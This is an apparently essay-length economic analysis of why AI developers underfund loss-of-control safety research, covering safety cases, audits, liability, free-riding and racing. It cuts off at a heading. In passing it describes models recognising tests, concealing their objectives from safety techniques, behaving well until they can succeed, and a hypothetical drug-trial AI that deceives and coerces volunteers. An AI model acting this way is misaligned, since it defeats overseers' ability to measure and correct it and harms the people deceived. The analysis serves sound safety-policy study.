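A safety case is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for each step. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) contains a detailed argument of this kind. Anthropic concludes that its models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that is both pervasive and unknown to the company. Its evidence is its experience with earlier models, its experiments with deliberately flawed training, its review of how it trained the current models, and its tests of their alignment. Anthropic judges that each of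 these on its own makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

Several moderate pieces of evidence can add up to a strong case, but only if they don't share a weakness. Suppose a dangerous model would get past each of four checks 30% of the time. It would get past all four less than 1% of the time if the checks fail independently, but still 30% of the time if the same hidden trait defeats them all. The ability to recognise tests could be such a trait, and Anthropic says one limit of its argument is that this ability may be more common than it believes.

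Another limit Anthropic lists is that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. Experience with earlier models helps only if the next one resembles them, so a buyer cannot simply apply the August argument to a much more capable model. A safety case can still show which assumptions to recheck. Anthropic also includes a review of the assessment by Claude, its own model. The review might find errors in the reasoning, but it can do little to answer the suspicion that Claude is misaligned.

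Interpretability could in principle reveal more than any test of behaviour. If researchers could read a model's aims from its internal workings, finding no hidden aims would be informative even if the model always behaved well under observation. Anthropic already uses such tools to look for signs that a model is treating a situation as a test. Showing that a model has no hidden aims is much harder, because researchers would need to know every form such an aim might take, and a more capable model might represent its aims differently. They can show a buyer that a tool finds aims they have planted in a model, but they can only infer whether it would find an aim that arose by itself in a stronger system.

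An outside audit helps with a different problem, the risk that the company is not telling the truth. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance. The lowest corresponds to the best current practice. At the highest, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company, but not deception by the model. The top two levels are not yet feasible. A buyer can learn from a good audit what the developer's best-informed staff know. That would largely solve Akerlof's problem, but the buyer would still be as uncertain as those staff about future systems.

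Existing reviews vary a good deal in depth. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), of METR, reviewed the misalignment part of Anthropic's August assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the assessment and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. They expected future reviews to have different terms.

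METR had much more access when it separately reviewed the section on automating AI research. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. If informed reviewers can disagree with a developer about models that both have studied, a buyer should expect less agreement about models that nobody has built. Brundage and colleagues also warn that an audit finding can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks, as the company changes its models and the software around them.

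Anthropic has told investors that checking could become harder. In the prospectus for its share offering in October 2026, the company said that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, partly by concealing their objectives or behaviour, and that its ability to measure how aligned they are "may decline as a result" (quoted in Nolan (2026), *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so this is not a forecast, but it comes from a seller with far better access to the models than any buyer has. If Anthropic's measurements get worse, the catch rate in the worked example will fall as models become more capable, and a market that worked for one generation of models might fail for the next.

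### Why aviation and medicine manage with partial checks

One reply is that no industry verifies its products completely, yet people still buy them. They buy plane tickets although an aircraft maker cannot prove that a new airliner will never crash, and they buy medicines although a trial of a few thousand people may miss a rare side effect. The worked example supports this reply, since catching a third of the hollow methods was enough when half of all methods were sound. Some of the research that Erlei and colleagues review also supports it. When customers could easily see restaurants' hygiene grades, hygiene improved and business moved towards the cleaner restaurants, although inspectors do not check every meal.

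These partial checks work because many past failures have shown which checks predict harm and roughly how much they miss. Inspectors measure the temperature of a restaurant's fridge because badly stored food has made people ill. Doctors accept lower blood pressure as a sign that a drug is working because long studies have linked high blood pressure to strokes. Many aviation rules were written in response to crashes. A test for loss-of-control research might look just as rigorous, but without such a record nobody would know what share of problems it catches in the systems that matter most. Erlei and colleagues add that most of the evidence for disclosure and certification comes from goods that are comparatively simple to regulate and whose quality buyers discover through use.

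Akerlof's remedies for hidden quality also require someone who can tell good work from bad. A guarantee moves the risk to the seller, but it requires a failure that both sides can recognise and a seller who can afford to pay. A brand name lets customers punish the company by buying less in future, but only if they learn that the product failed. Licensing works only if the licensing body knows what competent work looks like.

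Engineers can sometimes estimate the risk of a disaster without relying on a record of past ones. For example, they can estimate the chance of a nuclear meltdown from the failure rates of pumps, valves and backup generators. A buyer could assess parts of some AI agent safeguards in the same way, by measuring how often an alarm fails to sound or how long staff take to respond. The method works less well for the model itself because a model, unlike a pump, may behave differently when it is being tested.

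Researchers can also create failures on purpose. They can train models with hidden flaws, apply a safety method to them and count how many flaws it finds. Suppose that such a test catches 80% of hollow methods if the planted flaws resemble those of future systems, but only 20% if they don't. A buyer who thinks there is a probability *r* that they do should expect a catch rate of

0.2 + 0.6*r*.

If half of the methods on offer are sound, the market needs a catch rate of one third, so *r* only has to be about 22%. If a quarter are sound, *r* has to be about 96%. If a tenth are sound, even complete confidence in the planted flaws is not enough.

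The comparison with aviation and medicine is therefore stronger than the lack of past disasters suggests, but only where sound methods are fairly common or the systems resemble those that researchers can already test. A company could reasonably buy a monitor that had caught planted sabotage by today's agents, then have it retested with each new model. A method designed for systems that do not yet exist cannot be tested in a comparable way, so anyone paying for it now has to rely largely on their judgement of the researchers and their arguments.

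## How much of the loss falls on the developer

A developer knows its own models better than any outside buyer does, so it might pay for loss-of-control research that customers cannot assess. It also has a great deal to lose, but no more than the company is worth, and a severe loss of control could do thousands of times as much harm to other people. A simple economic model shows which research a self-interested developer would still buy.

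### A model of the gap

Suppose a developer's AI systems carry a risk *p*₀ of causing a catastrophe, and that spending *s* on research lowers this risk to

*p*₀ · e^(−*ks*).

The number *k* measures how effective the research is. If *k* is 0.5 per billion dollars, every $1.4 billion spent on research halves the remaining risk, whereas halving it takes $69 billion if *k* is 0.01.

If the catastrophe would wipe out the developer's whole value *V*, the developer's total cost is the research bill plus the expected loss:

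*s* + *p*₀*V* · e^(−*ks*).

This total is smallest when the last dollar of research prevents exactly one dollar of expected loss. That happens when *kp*₀*V* · e^(−*ks*) equals 1, so the developer should spend

*s* = ln(*kp*₀*V*) / *k*.

If *kp*₀*V* is less than 1, even the first dollar prevents less than a dollar of loss, so the developer spends nothing. The calculation for society is the same, except that *H*, the harm to everyone, replaces *V*.

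The table uses assumed values of 5% for *p*₀, $1 trillion for *V* and $3,400 trillion for *H*. The value for *H* is 340 million lives, roughly the population of the United States, at $10 million each.

| *k* (per $bn) | Cost of halving the risk | Developer spends | Risk left | Society would spend | Risk left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $1.4bn | $6.4bn | 0.2% | $22.7bn | 0.00006% |
| 0.1 | $6.9bn | $16.1bn | 1% | $97bn | 0.0003% |
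| 0.05 | $14bn | $18.3bn | 2% | $181bn | 0.0006% |
| 0.01 | $69bn | nothing | 5% | $744bn | 0.003% |

When research is cheap and effective, the developer spends more than a quarter of what society would, but leaves over 3,000 times as much risk because it stops once the remaining danger to itself is small. The developer funds no research if it is slow and expensive, although society would spend hundreds of billions of dollars on it. The developer funds research only when *k* is above 0.02, the value at which the first billion dollars removes about 2% of the risk.

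A larger developer budget also doesn't necessarily buy more protection. As research becomes less effective, the budget first rises, because each reduction in risk costs more, and then falls sharply. It never exceeds about $18 billion, however strong the case for spending more.

Uncertainty about whether the research will work has a similar effect. Suppose a line of research with a *k* of 0.5 has only a 3% chance of working. The developer's first dollar then prevents 75 cents of its own expected loss, so it spends nothing, while society would still spend about $16 billion. A company that discounts the future at 10% a year also treats a loss ten years away as 39% of its size, so research against that loss has to be about 2.6 times as effective before the company will fund it. A self-interested developer therefore has more reason to fund work like monitoring today's agents than long-term work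 on systems that nobody has built.

### How far to trust the numbers

All the inputs are assumptions. The 5% risk matches the median answer about an extinction-level event in a 2023 survey of AI experts, which *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites. That survey covered AI in general, not one company. The value of a life is roughly the figure that American policymakers use, according to *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025). The harm figure is far too low for human extinction because it leaves out everyone outside the United States and all future generations, and it is too high for many limited catastrophes.

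The assumed company value is realistic. Anthropic was worth $1.8 trillion at the end of its first day of public trading in November 2026, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Becomes World’s 7th Most Valuable Company After IPO* (2026). Private share sales in July implied a value of $908 billion for OpenAI, according to Dina's *Anthropic hits a $1.2T valuation, overtaking OpenAI* (2026). Using these values would change the developer's spending on the most effective research only slightly, to $7.6 billion for Anthropic and $6.2 billion for OpenAI, and both companies would still spend nothing on the least effective research.

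The conclusion that a developer would spend nothing on the slow research is not firm. In the model, a developer starts spending on it once the company is worth $2 trillion. *Anthropic is now a public company worth more than $1 trillion* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that Anthropic was briefly worth more than that. At $2.1 trillion, a developer would spend about $5 billion, enough to lower the risk from 5% to 4.8%. A developer that belongs to a larger company, as Google DeepMind does, also risks the parent's other businesses. The model also leaves out the founder's own life, which a founder may value more than the company.

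The tiny risks in the last column of the table are the most doubtful, because they assume that each billion spent removes the same fraction of the remaining risk indefinitely. Some risk may remain whatever anyone spends. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) also assumes that safety knowledge lowers risk exponentially, but with diminishing returns to the computing power used to gain that knowledge. A developer that quadruples the share of its computing power devoted to safety learns only 1.5 times as fast.

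Other economists, using different methods, have also found that society should spend heavily on reducing AI risk. Jones finds that spending at least 1% of national output a year, or roughly $300 billion for the United States, is justified in most of the scenarios considered, even if future generations are given no weight. As a precedent, Jones notes that the United States gave up about 4% of its output during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of around 0.3%. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) estimates that a planner acting for everyone would give up at least 10% of consumption each year, even using the lowest risk estimates from AI experts. Actual spending on safety and alignment research is close to zero as a share of world output. Estimates of what society should spend vary a great deal with the assumptions, but a developer that counts only its own losses would have no reason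 to spend nearly that much.

### What rivals do to the incentive

A developer with competitors has even less reason to pay, because it controls only part of the risk. Suppose three developers of equal value each contribute a third of the 5% risk, and a catastrophe caused by any of them would ruin all three. If *k* is 0.5 and they don't share their research, each will spend $4.2 billion, for a total of $12.7 billion, and the total remaining risk will be about 0.6%. Research also has to be three times as effective as before to be worth buying.

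The three would do better to pool their research. They would spend $8.6 billion once and apply the results everywhere, leaving a risk of about 0.07%. That costs a third less than working separately and leaves a ninth of the risk.

But if all three can use the research, each would prefer that another paid for it. A developer that considers only its own losses wants $6.4 billion spent on research. Once one developer has spent that much, the other two are equally protected and gain nothing by adding to it, so the industry spends $6.4 billion instead of $8.6 billion. If the developers differ in value, the most valuable one has the strongest reason to pay, and the others can wait for it to pay.

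For cheap research, this free-riding explains little of the shortfall from society's $22.7 billion. Most of the shortfall arises because developers ignore losses to people outside the industry. For slow research, free-riding can determine whether developers fund any work at all. With a *k* of 0.01, the three developers would jointly spend about $41 billion, but none would spend anything on its own.

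Safety work can also make a developer fall behind its competitors. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a developer that starts with 50% of its chips training better models, 5% doing safety research and 45% serving customers. Giving safety more chips means either slower progress or worse service, so the cost of the research includes any business lost to a faster rival. In 2023, OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to aligning superintelligent systems over the next four years. How much business a developer loses by keeping such a promise depends heavily on what its competitors do in the meantime.

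In a paper on racing, Gan treats this contest as a separate cause of danger. In the main scenario, three competing developers take 18 months to go from an AI that automates programming to one that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe during that time. If a common rule limited the computing power each could use to make models more capable, the same progress would take 69 months and the risk would be about 4%. The 75% is an input Gan took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and is not a forecast.

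The contest for commercial leadership accounts for about 65% of the gap between racing and the common rule if the risk at full speed is 75%, and 44% if that risk is 25%. The rest comes from each developer ignoring the losses its speed imposes on its rivals. These shares are averages, because the answer depends on which cause is removed first. A law that made developers bear all of those losses would therefore leave much of the race in place. Better-funded safety work would too. If every developer had to devote 25% of its computing power to safety, the risk in the 75% scenario would fall only to about 54%.

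Gan also concludes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, voluntary commitments that six companies signed in September 2026, would not slow the race. Its audits might lower the risk by encouraging more safety work, but they do not change what a developer gains by moving faster.

In other models too, competition can lead firms to take more risk. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn find that when the same resources are divided among more firms, the firms put more of them into speed and less into safety. Above a certain market size, firms race even though reaching the goal would, on average, leave them worse off. In *AI Safety and Competition* (2026), Choi, Jeon and Menicucci find that firms may release products too early in order to be first, but may also hold back and let their rivals run the risky experiments. Competition raised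 safety spending among Tsoy's travel agencies, however, because customers rewarded each agency for making fewer errors.

Fear of a shared disaster can hold competitors back. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models when two profit-maximising firms would slow down without government help. If the firms are level with each other, both can pause as long as their technology is not too far ahead of what is safe. Beyond that point, both race. This result is a fair objection to the idea that companies in a race can never restrain themselves, but it is less reassuring about research funding. The model assumes that safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate whatever the firms do, so they choose whether to wait for it but not whether to fund it.

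### In what sense the research is a public good

Economists call a good rival if using it leaves less for others, and excludable if its owner can keep out people who do not pay. A public good is neither. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) applied these tests to AI safety. An oil reserve is a private good, both rival and excludable. Fish in the open sea are rival, but it is hard to keep other boats away. An academic journal is what economists call a club good, because the publisher can demand a subscription, but a million people can read an article without using it up. A stable climate is a public good.

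A lower risk of losing control of AI is a public good, like a stable climate, but producing it requires private goods such as chips and researchers' working hours, which whoever does the research has to pay for. One developer's use of the resulting knowledge doesn't leave less for others, but a developer can keep it secret or patent it for a time. Blomquist and colleagues expect such knowledge to spread through the field eventually. Friedman adds that others may copy or reverse-engineer alignment tools once a developer releases them, which makes it hard for the developer to profit from them.

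A company can sell access to software that monitors AI agents, but it can't charge everyone else who is safer because its customers' agents are under control. The price therefore reflects only what the monitoring is worth to the customer. Similarly, a method that the whole field could use for free may earn its inventor almost nothing, even if it greatly benefits the world.

The severity of the underfunding also depends on how individual efforts combine. Some safety problems need a single breakthrough that everyone can then adopt, so one rich or determined funder could be enough. Blomquist and colleagues suggest formal verification (mathematical proof that a system meets a specification) as a possible example. Progress on other problems is limited by the least careful participant. If one developer runs its agents without monitoring, its rivals' spending on their own monitoring does little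 to protect the world. Even a well-funded breakthrough in monitoring could therefore fail to protect anyone if the developer that most needs it never installs it.

Developers have a private reason to pay for safety research that also improves their products. Blomquist and colleagues describe alignment research, scalable oversight and reliability improvements as closely tied to capability. They list monitoring tools, testing procedures, incident plans and shutdown mechanisms as work that developers can separate fairly cleanly from making models more capable. Research in the first group improves the product, but the developer also has a reason to keep the results to itself, and the work may bring more dangerous systems closer. Because safety and product work overlap, companies can also describe ordinary product improvements as safety research, so a large "safety" budget may fund little work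 that benefits anyone outside the company.

Calling AI safety a public good could do some harm. Blomquist and colleagues warn that companies may invest less if they expect to bear the costs and have to share the results. The label may also weaken the responsibility of the few developers that create most of the risk, since work that is considered everyone's responsibility is easily left undone. This seems a real danger in political argument, but it doesn't change the economics. A developer that called its research private still couldn't charge most of the people who benefit from it.

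### Why the threat of damages runs out

The usual remedy when a company endangers other people is to make it pay for the harm. If a developer expected to pay the whole $3,400 trillion, its *V* in the model would become *H* and it would spend what society wants. But no court could collect that much, and no court would exist after human extinction. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) explains why damages also fail for much smaller harms. A person with $30,000 treats an accident that would bring a $100,000 judgment the same as one that would bring a $30,000 judgment, because either would take everything they have.

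Shavell's model has the same mathematical form as the spending model. The injurer chooses a level of care, care lowers the probability of an accident, and the injurer can lose no more than its assets. Under strict liability, where the injurer pays for any harm it causes however careful it was, an injurer with assets below a certain level takes no care. Above that level, care rises with assets. The developer that spends nothing on slow research is like the injurer that takes no care, because its assets are small compared with the harm, even if it is one of the most valuable companies in the world.

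Limited assets also affect whether a company takes a risk at all. Shavell's example is an electricity company with $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. The law professor Gabriel Weil gives an AI version in *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, an AXRP podcast interview. Suppose a new system has a 50% chance of earning its developer $100 billion and a one in a million chance of destroying the world. The expected gain is $50 billion. At $10 million a life, the expected loss to the world's eight billion people is $80 billion, so the system should stay switched off. But a developer worth $1 trillion can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is only $1 million.

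Under negligence law, a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, so it can avoid liability by taking enough care. Shavell shows that this gives a stronger incentive than strict liability, and that it can bring about full care even when the company's assets are smaller than the harm. In the spending model with a *k* of 0.5, a $1 trillion developer would take full care against any harm up to about $2.7 trillion. It would not do so against the $3,400 trillion harm, because full care would cost $22.7 billion, while spending $6.4 billion and risking bankruptcy would cost about $8.4 billion in total on average.

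Negligence law could in principle make developers pay for smaller catastrophes, but a court has to know what reasonable care would have been. Weil points out in *Your AI Breaks It?* that the victim must identify an established precaution that the developer neglected and prove that it would have prevented the injury. If nobody knows how to keep a more capable system under control, no such precaution exists. Courts are also unlikely to ask whether the developer should have built the system at all, just as they ask whether a driver was speeding but not whether the trip was necessary.

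Shavell considered several other remedies, including safety regulation, criminal penalties, minimum asset requirements and compulsory insurance. Shavell (2005) showed in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that compulsory insurance improves care only if insurers can observe that care. A minimum asset requirement would keep out small developers, but no company has enough assets to cover the largest harms.

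### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil proposes that when an AI system causes a harm small enough for a court to deal with, and the same behaviour could easily have ended in catastrophe, the court should add punitive damages for the risk the developer took. He imagines an AI system that runs a drug trial. It cannot find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part, and some of them fall ill. They would receive compensation, and the developer or the drug company would also pay for the chance that a system that behaves like this could have done something far more ambitious.

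In the podcast interview, Weil suggests some illustrative odds. Suppose a system that caused a limited harm also had a one in 10,000 chance of killing a million people. At $10 million a life, that risk would be worth $1 billion. A one in a million chance of human extinction would add $80 billion. A leading developer could pay these sums. Nobody has estimated such odds for the July break-in at Hugging Face, but the first risk alone would have produced a $1 billion award, ten times the value of the computing that Hugging Face asked OpenAI for.

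The proposal could change behaviour substantially even if it made developers pay for only part of the harm. Suppose there were ten near misses for every catastrophe, each serious enough for the damages to bankrupt the developer. At a 5% risk of catastrophe, the developer's chance of bankruptcy would be about 40%. In the spending model, a developer that would otherwise not pay for the slow research with a *k* of 0.01 would spend around $150 billion on it. Weil also argues that the near misses need not happen, because a company that expects to pay for them will try to prevent them.

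That result depends on the research reducing both near misses and catastrophes. Weil acknowledges that developers might learn to prevent the small failures that lead to lawsuits without reducing the larger danger. For example, a developer could train its drug-trial system not to deceive volunteers without removing the underlying tendency to deceive. Weil would therefore set punitive damages higher where preventing the small harm would also have reduced the large risk, and lower where it would not. The principle is right, but applying it would require a jury to judge how closely the two risks are linked, which specialists cannot yet measure.

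Punitive damages also depend on how many near misses occur for each catastrophe. Weil estimates that with 1,000, they can cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest sum a company could insure. With only ten, they probably cannot deter the most extreme risks. Even the higher ratio is enough only when catastrophe is very unlikely. At a 5% risk, it would imply 50 expected near misses, and a company bankrupted by damages for the first could not pay for the rest. The patient system described earlier, which behaves well until it can succeed, might produce no near misses, in which case punitive damages would have the least effect on the systems that most need restraining.

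American courts are also unlikely to adopt the idea on their own. They normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and the Constitution limits how far such damages can exceed the victim's compensation. Weil acknowledges that two more prestigious scholars, Polinsky and Shavell, failed to persuade the courts to adopt a similar reform. A state legislature could remove the malice or recklessness requirement, though the constitutional question would remain. Developers might then move to places with weaker laws, and governments that build their own systems would have little to fear from a lawsuit.

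Even under a perfect law, disagreement about the size of the risk is a problem, because the developer's spending depends on its managers' estimate of *p*₀. If managers at a developer worth $1 trillion put the risk at one in a million instead of 5%, they see an expected loss of $1 million and spend nothing on any research in the table. The prospect of paying a few billion dollars in damages for a near miss would do little to change that decision if they consider a near miss almost impossible.

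Weil expects developers to underinvest in alignment and safety research even if they have to pay for all the harm they cause, because the research is a public good. A developer that fears damages has a reason to make its own systems safer, but not to produce knowledge that helps its rivals. Weil suggests prizes, government subsidies and philanthropy to make up the shortfall.

### Making rivals share the bill

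Friedman's proposal deals more directly with this last problem. If a developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay all the damages, the other developers would have to pay the rest, each owing a share based on how risky it was. The proposal is modeled on guaranty associations in American states, through which insurance companies pay the claims that a failed competitor owes.

Rivals would then have a reason to care about each other's safety. A developer that found a better way to detect deceptive models would gain by sharing it, because rivals that used it would be less likely to cause harm that the developer would have to pay for. Friedman expects developers to agree on common safety practices and outside audits, perhaps with an exemption from competition law. In the spending model, three developers worth $1 trillion each would, if they acted as one, buy $41 billion of the slow research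 that none of them would buy alone.

Shared liability would have the most effect on losses too large for one developer to pay but not too large for the industry. A legal duty to share the damages would add nothing in a catastrophe that destroyed all the developers, because each would already lose everything. It would also make no difference to a loss that one company could pay. Friedman compares possible AI disasters with Hurricane Katrina, which did about $125 billion of damage, and with the Covid-19 pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. Anthropic or OpenAI could in principle cover the first from its own value, but the second is about six times what the two companies are worth together.

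One objection is that developers will take more risks if others pay for the consequences. Friedman replies that rivals could be made to pay only after the developer has lost everything it has, as happens when an insurer fails, so the developer would keep all its existing reasons to be careful. Friedman also observes that the public already pays for the risks a developer cannot cover. Moving that cost to rivals puts it on companies with the knowledge and motive to object. This is a good answer if rivals pay only once the responsible company has nothing left. But Friedman is tempted by exceptions, such as saving a developer close to a safety breakthrough, and each exception would weaken the answer.

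A more serious problem is that rivals may be unable to reduce the risk they are liable for. Shavell noted that extending liability to other parties reduces danger only to the extent that they can control the one causing it. Unlike a parent company dealing with its subsidiary, Anthropic cannot order OpenAI to delay a training run, and OpenAI has good commercial reasons not to let Anthropic inspect its models. They could agree to inspections, but each company would still prefer the others to do the policing, since a safer rival benefits every company that shares the liability.

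The formula for dividing the bill also matters. Friedman suggests estimating each company's riskiness from measures such as its computing power, model size and AI revenue. These are easy to check, but they measure a developer's size, not how well it controls its systems. A developer that doubled its loss-of-control research would owe the same share. If someone could judge the quality of that research, including it in the formula would restore the incentive, and developers would then have a reason to buy whatever work the assessors happened to reward.

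## Whether founders will pay to save themselves

A developer can lose no more in damages than it owns, but human extinction would also kill the people who run the company. They control the research budget, so if they want to live, they may pay for loss-of-control research even if no customer, court or shareholder asks for it.

This objection is strong because none of the argument's three premises rules it out. Founders can act on a forecast, so they don't need to learn from surviving customers. They can question the researchers and read internal test results, and they may fund a method that nobody can verify, much as a dying patient may pay for an experimental drug. They also can't use bankruptcy to leave the loss to others, because the loss would include their own lives.

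### What a founder's life adds to the budget

The basic spending model counts only the company's value. Suppose that a founder who controls the budget owns a fraction *f* of the company and values survival at *L*. The founder bears that fraction of the research bill and of the company's losses, but the whole loss of their own life. The founder's expected cost is

*fs* + *p*₀(*fV* + *L*) · e^(−*ks*).

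Dividing by *f* does not change which budget is best, and it gives

*s* + *p*₀(*V* + *L*/*f*) · e^(−*ks*).

This is the company's formula with *L*/*f* added to the company's value. A founder who values survival at $20 billion and bears 2% of the company's costs therefore acts as if another $1 trillion were at stake. The table again assumes a 5% risk and a company worth $1 trillion.

| Founder values survival at | Acts as if at stake | Spending if *k* = 0.5 | Risk left | Spending if *k* = 0.01 | Risk left |
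|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | $1tn | $6.4bn | 0.2% | nothing | 5% |
| $20bn | $2tn | $7.8bn | 0.1% | nothing | 5% |
| $50bn | $3.5tn | $8.9bn | 0.06% | $56bn | 2.9% |
| $100bn | $6tn | $10bn | 0.03% | $110bn | 1.7% |

A founder who values survival at $20 billion adds about $1.4 billion to the budget for effective research, which halves the remaining risk. The founder still spends nothing on the slow research, because at $2 trillion the first dollar exactly breaks even. A founder who valued survival at $50 billion would spend heavily on the slow research.

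Nobody knows which row is right. Someone who values their survival at $20 billion would pay up to $20 million to avoid a one in 1,000 chance of death. At $10 million a life, avoiding the same risk is worth $10,000. Some very rich people would surely pay more than $20 million.

But the table assumes that the founder's company creates all of the risk. If it creates only a third, even a founder who values survival at $100 billion spends nothing on the slow research. The table also assumes that every catastrophe kills the founder. A bounded loss of control that killed one person in a hundred would kill about 80 million people, but the founder's chance of dying would be about 1%. The extra $1 trillion would shrink to $10 billion, so a founder's fear of dying does little to prevent disasters that most people survive.

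### Why the same founder may keep building

Research costs a founder little because other shareholders bear most of the expense, but it is expensive for a founder to stop building more capable systems. Suppose the total risk from all developers is 12%, and it would fall to 10% if one founder's company stopped. To a founder who values their own survival at $20 billion, that reduction is worth $0.4 billion. If stopping would wipe out half of a $20 billion holding, it would cost the founder $10 billion, or 25 times as much.

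If research could remove the same two percentage points, the founder would let the company spend up to $20 billion on it for survival alone, because the founder's share of the cost would be $0.4 billion. A founder can therefore sincerely spend billions on safety and still refuse to stop.

Some research might also lead regulators to halt the company's work. A study with a 10% chance of doing so costs the founder $1 billion on average, however small its budget. Founders therefore have more reason to fund research that would make their systems safer than research that might show the systems are too dangerous to build.

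### Optimism, fatalism and personal gain

People who think advanced AI is too dangerous to build are less likely to start companies that build it, so those who do start them may underestimate the danger. Suppose ten people could each start a leading AI company, and each has a 20% chance of misjudging the risk badly enough to go ahead. There is an 89% chance that at least one of them will. If that founder believes the risk is 1% when it is really 5%, they will spend $4.6 billion on the effective research instead of $7.8 billion. That leaves a true risk of 0.5%, five times what a founder who judged the risk correctly would leave.

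Two founders have publicly put the probability that AI destroys humanity above the 5% used in the model. Dario Amodei, co-founder and chief executive of Anthropic, has put it at between 10% and 25%, according to Nolan. Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, has put it as high as 20%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

It is less clear what Amodei's numbers refer to. When asked about AI destroying humanity, he gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" (Axios, *Amodei on AI*, 2025). In 2023 he put the risk that AI would go wrong at "maybe 10% or 20%" (Fortune, 2023). Neither answer necessarily refers to extinction, loss of control, or a disaster that Anthropic itself causes.

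Founders could also be unusually optimistic about their ability to manage the danger. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks very small, and that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said in September 2026 that the company still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. A founder can think AI in general is very dangerous and still think their own company's systems are fairly safe, and the second belief determines how much the founder spends on making them safer.

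A founder may also expect rivals to build dangerous systems whatever the founder does. If those systems have a 50% chance of killing everyone, removing the risk from the founder's own company saves the founder's life only half as often, so it is worth half as much. A founder who is certain that rivals' systems will kill everyone has no selfish reason to pay for safety.

Some founders also expect AI to save lives, possibly including their own. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and says AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Suppose each year of delay gives a founder a 0.3% chance of dying from something that advanced AI would have cured. A one-year delay still improves the founder's chances of survival if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by more than 0.3 percentage points. The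 hope of a cure is therefore a poor reason for a healthy, middle-aged founder to refuse a short delay, though a better one for somebody old or ill.

In July 2025 Elon Musk said AI would most likely be good, but that if it wasn't, he would "at least like to be alive to see it happen". Someone who wants to see advanced AI arrive, even if it turns out badly, has less reason to slow it down.

### A race that shared danger does not slow

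*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026), first circulated in December 2025, gives another reason why fear of death might not restrain competitors. It models two players racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all human cognitive tasks. Tan mainly has the United States and China in mind, but applies some of the reasoning to company leaders.

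The first player to deploy pays a cost *I*. The system is safe with probability π, which rises with the time spent on safety research. If it is safe, the players divide a prize *W*, with a share *q* going to the loser. If it is unsafe, both suffer a catastrophe that costs each of them *D*. Their expected payoffs are

leader: (1 − *q*)π*W* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

follower: *q*π*W* − (1 − π)*D*.

A player deploys once leading is better than following. The catastrophe term is the same in both payoffs, so it cancels, and leading is better whenever

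*W* > *I* / ((1 − 2*q*)π).

This condition does not depend on the size of the catastrophe. Suppose the prize is worth $5 trillion, the follower gets none of it, deployment costs $0.1 trillion, and the system has a 90% chance of being safe. If a catastrophe would cost each player $100 trillion, the leader expects to lose $5.6 trillion and the follower $10 trillion, so each player would rather lead even though both expect a loss.

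Deployment, considered on its own, is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds $11.2 trillion, but the players will race for any prize above $0.11 trillion. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region". Making the catastrophe ten times worse raises the top of the range to about $111 trillion and leaves the bottom unchanged.

Nuclear deterrence works differently because a country that holds back from a first strike can expect to survive if its rival does too. In Tan's race, holding back does not protect a competitor, because the rival deploys instead and its failure would be just as deadly.

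The incentive to race is even stronger if each player thinks its own system is safer than its rival's. Leading is then worth more, by *D* multiplied by the difference between the two probabilities of safety, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". In the example, a difference of five percentage points is worth $5 trillion, as much as the prize. The premium grows with the size of the catastrophe, so the founders who fear it most may have the strongest reason to hurry. Tan finds this reasoning in public statements by Amodei, Musk and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, though they can't all be right that their own company is the safest.

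The model's main weakness is its assumption that if one player waits, the other will deploy. In the example, both players would get zero if neither deployed, which is far better than losing $5.6 trillion. A player who trusted the other to wait should therefore wait too. Tan contrasts the model with earlier work by Abraham, Kavner and Moon at the RAND Corporation, in which players decide whether to cooperate before the race begins. They found that cooperation can last if the expected cost of misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first.

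Tan also assumes that the players are identical and that the loser gets almost nothing. Second place has been worth much more than that so far, since OpenAI and Anthropic each earn billions of dollars a quarter. Tan proposes sharing the prize, among other remedies, but in the example the players would wait as long as society would want only if the loser received almost half of it.

The model is more informative about deployment timing than about research budgets, because its players cannot buy faster progress on safety. If they could, the catastrophe would no longer cancel out of their calculations. In the example, a one-percentage-point increase in the chance that the leader's own system is safe would be worth about $1.05 trillion to the leader. Tan's argument therefore gives good reason to fear that founders will deploy too early, but no reason to think they will refuse to fund research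 that doesn't slow them down.

### What Anthropic's founders control

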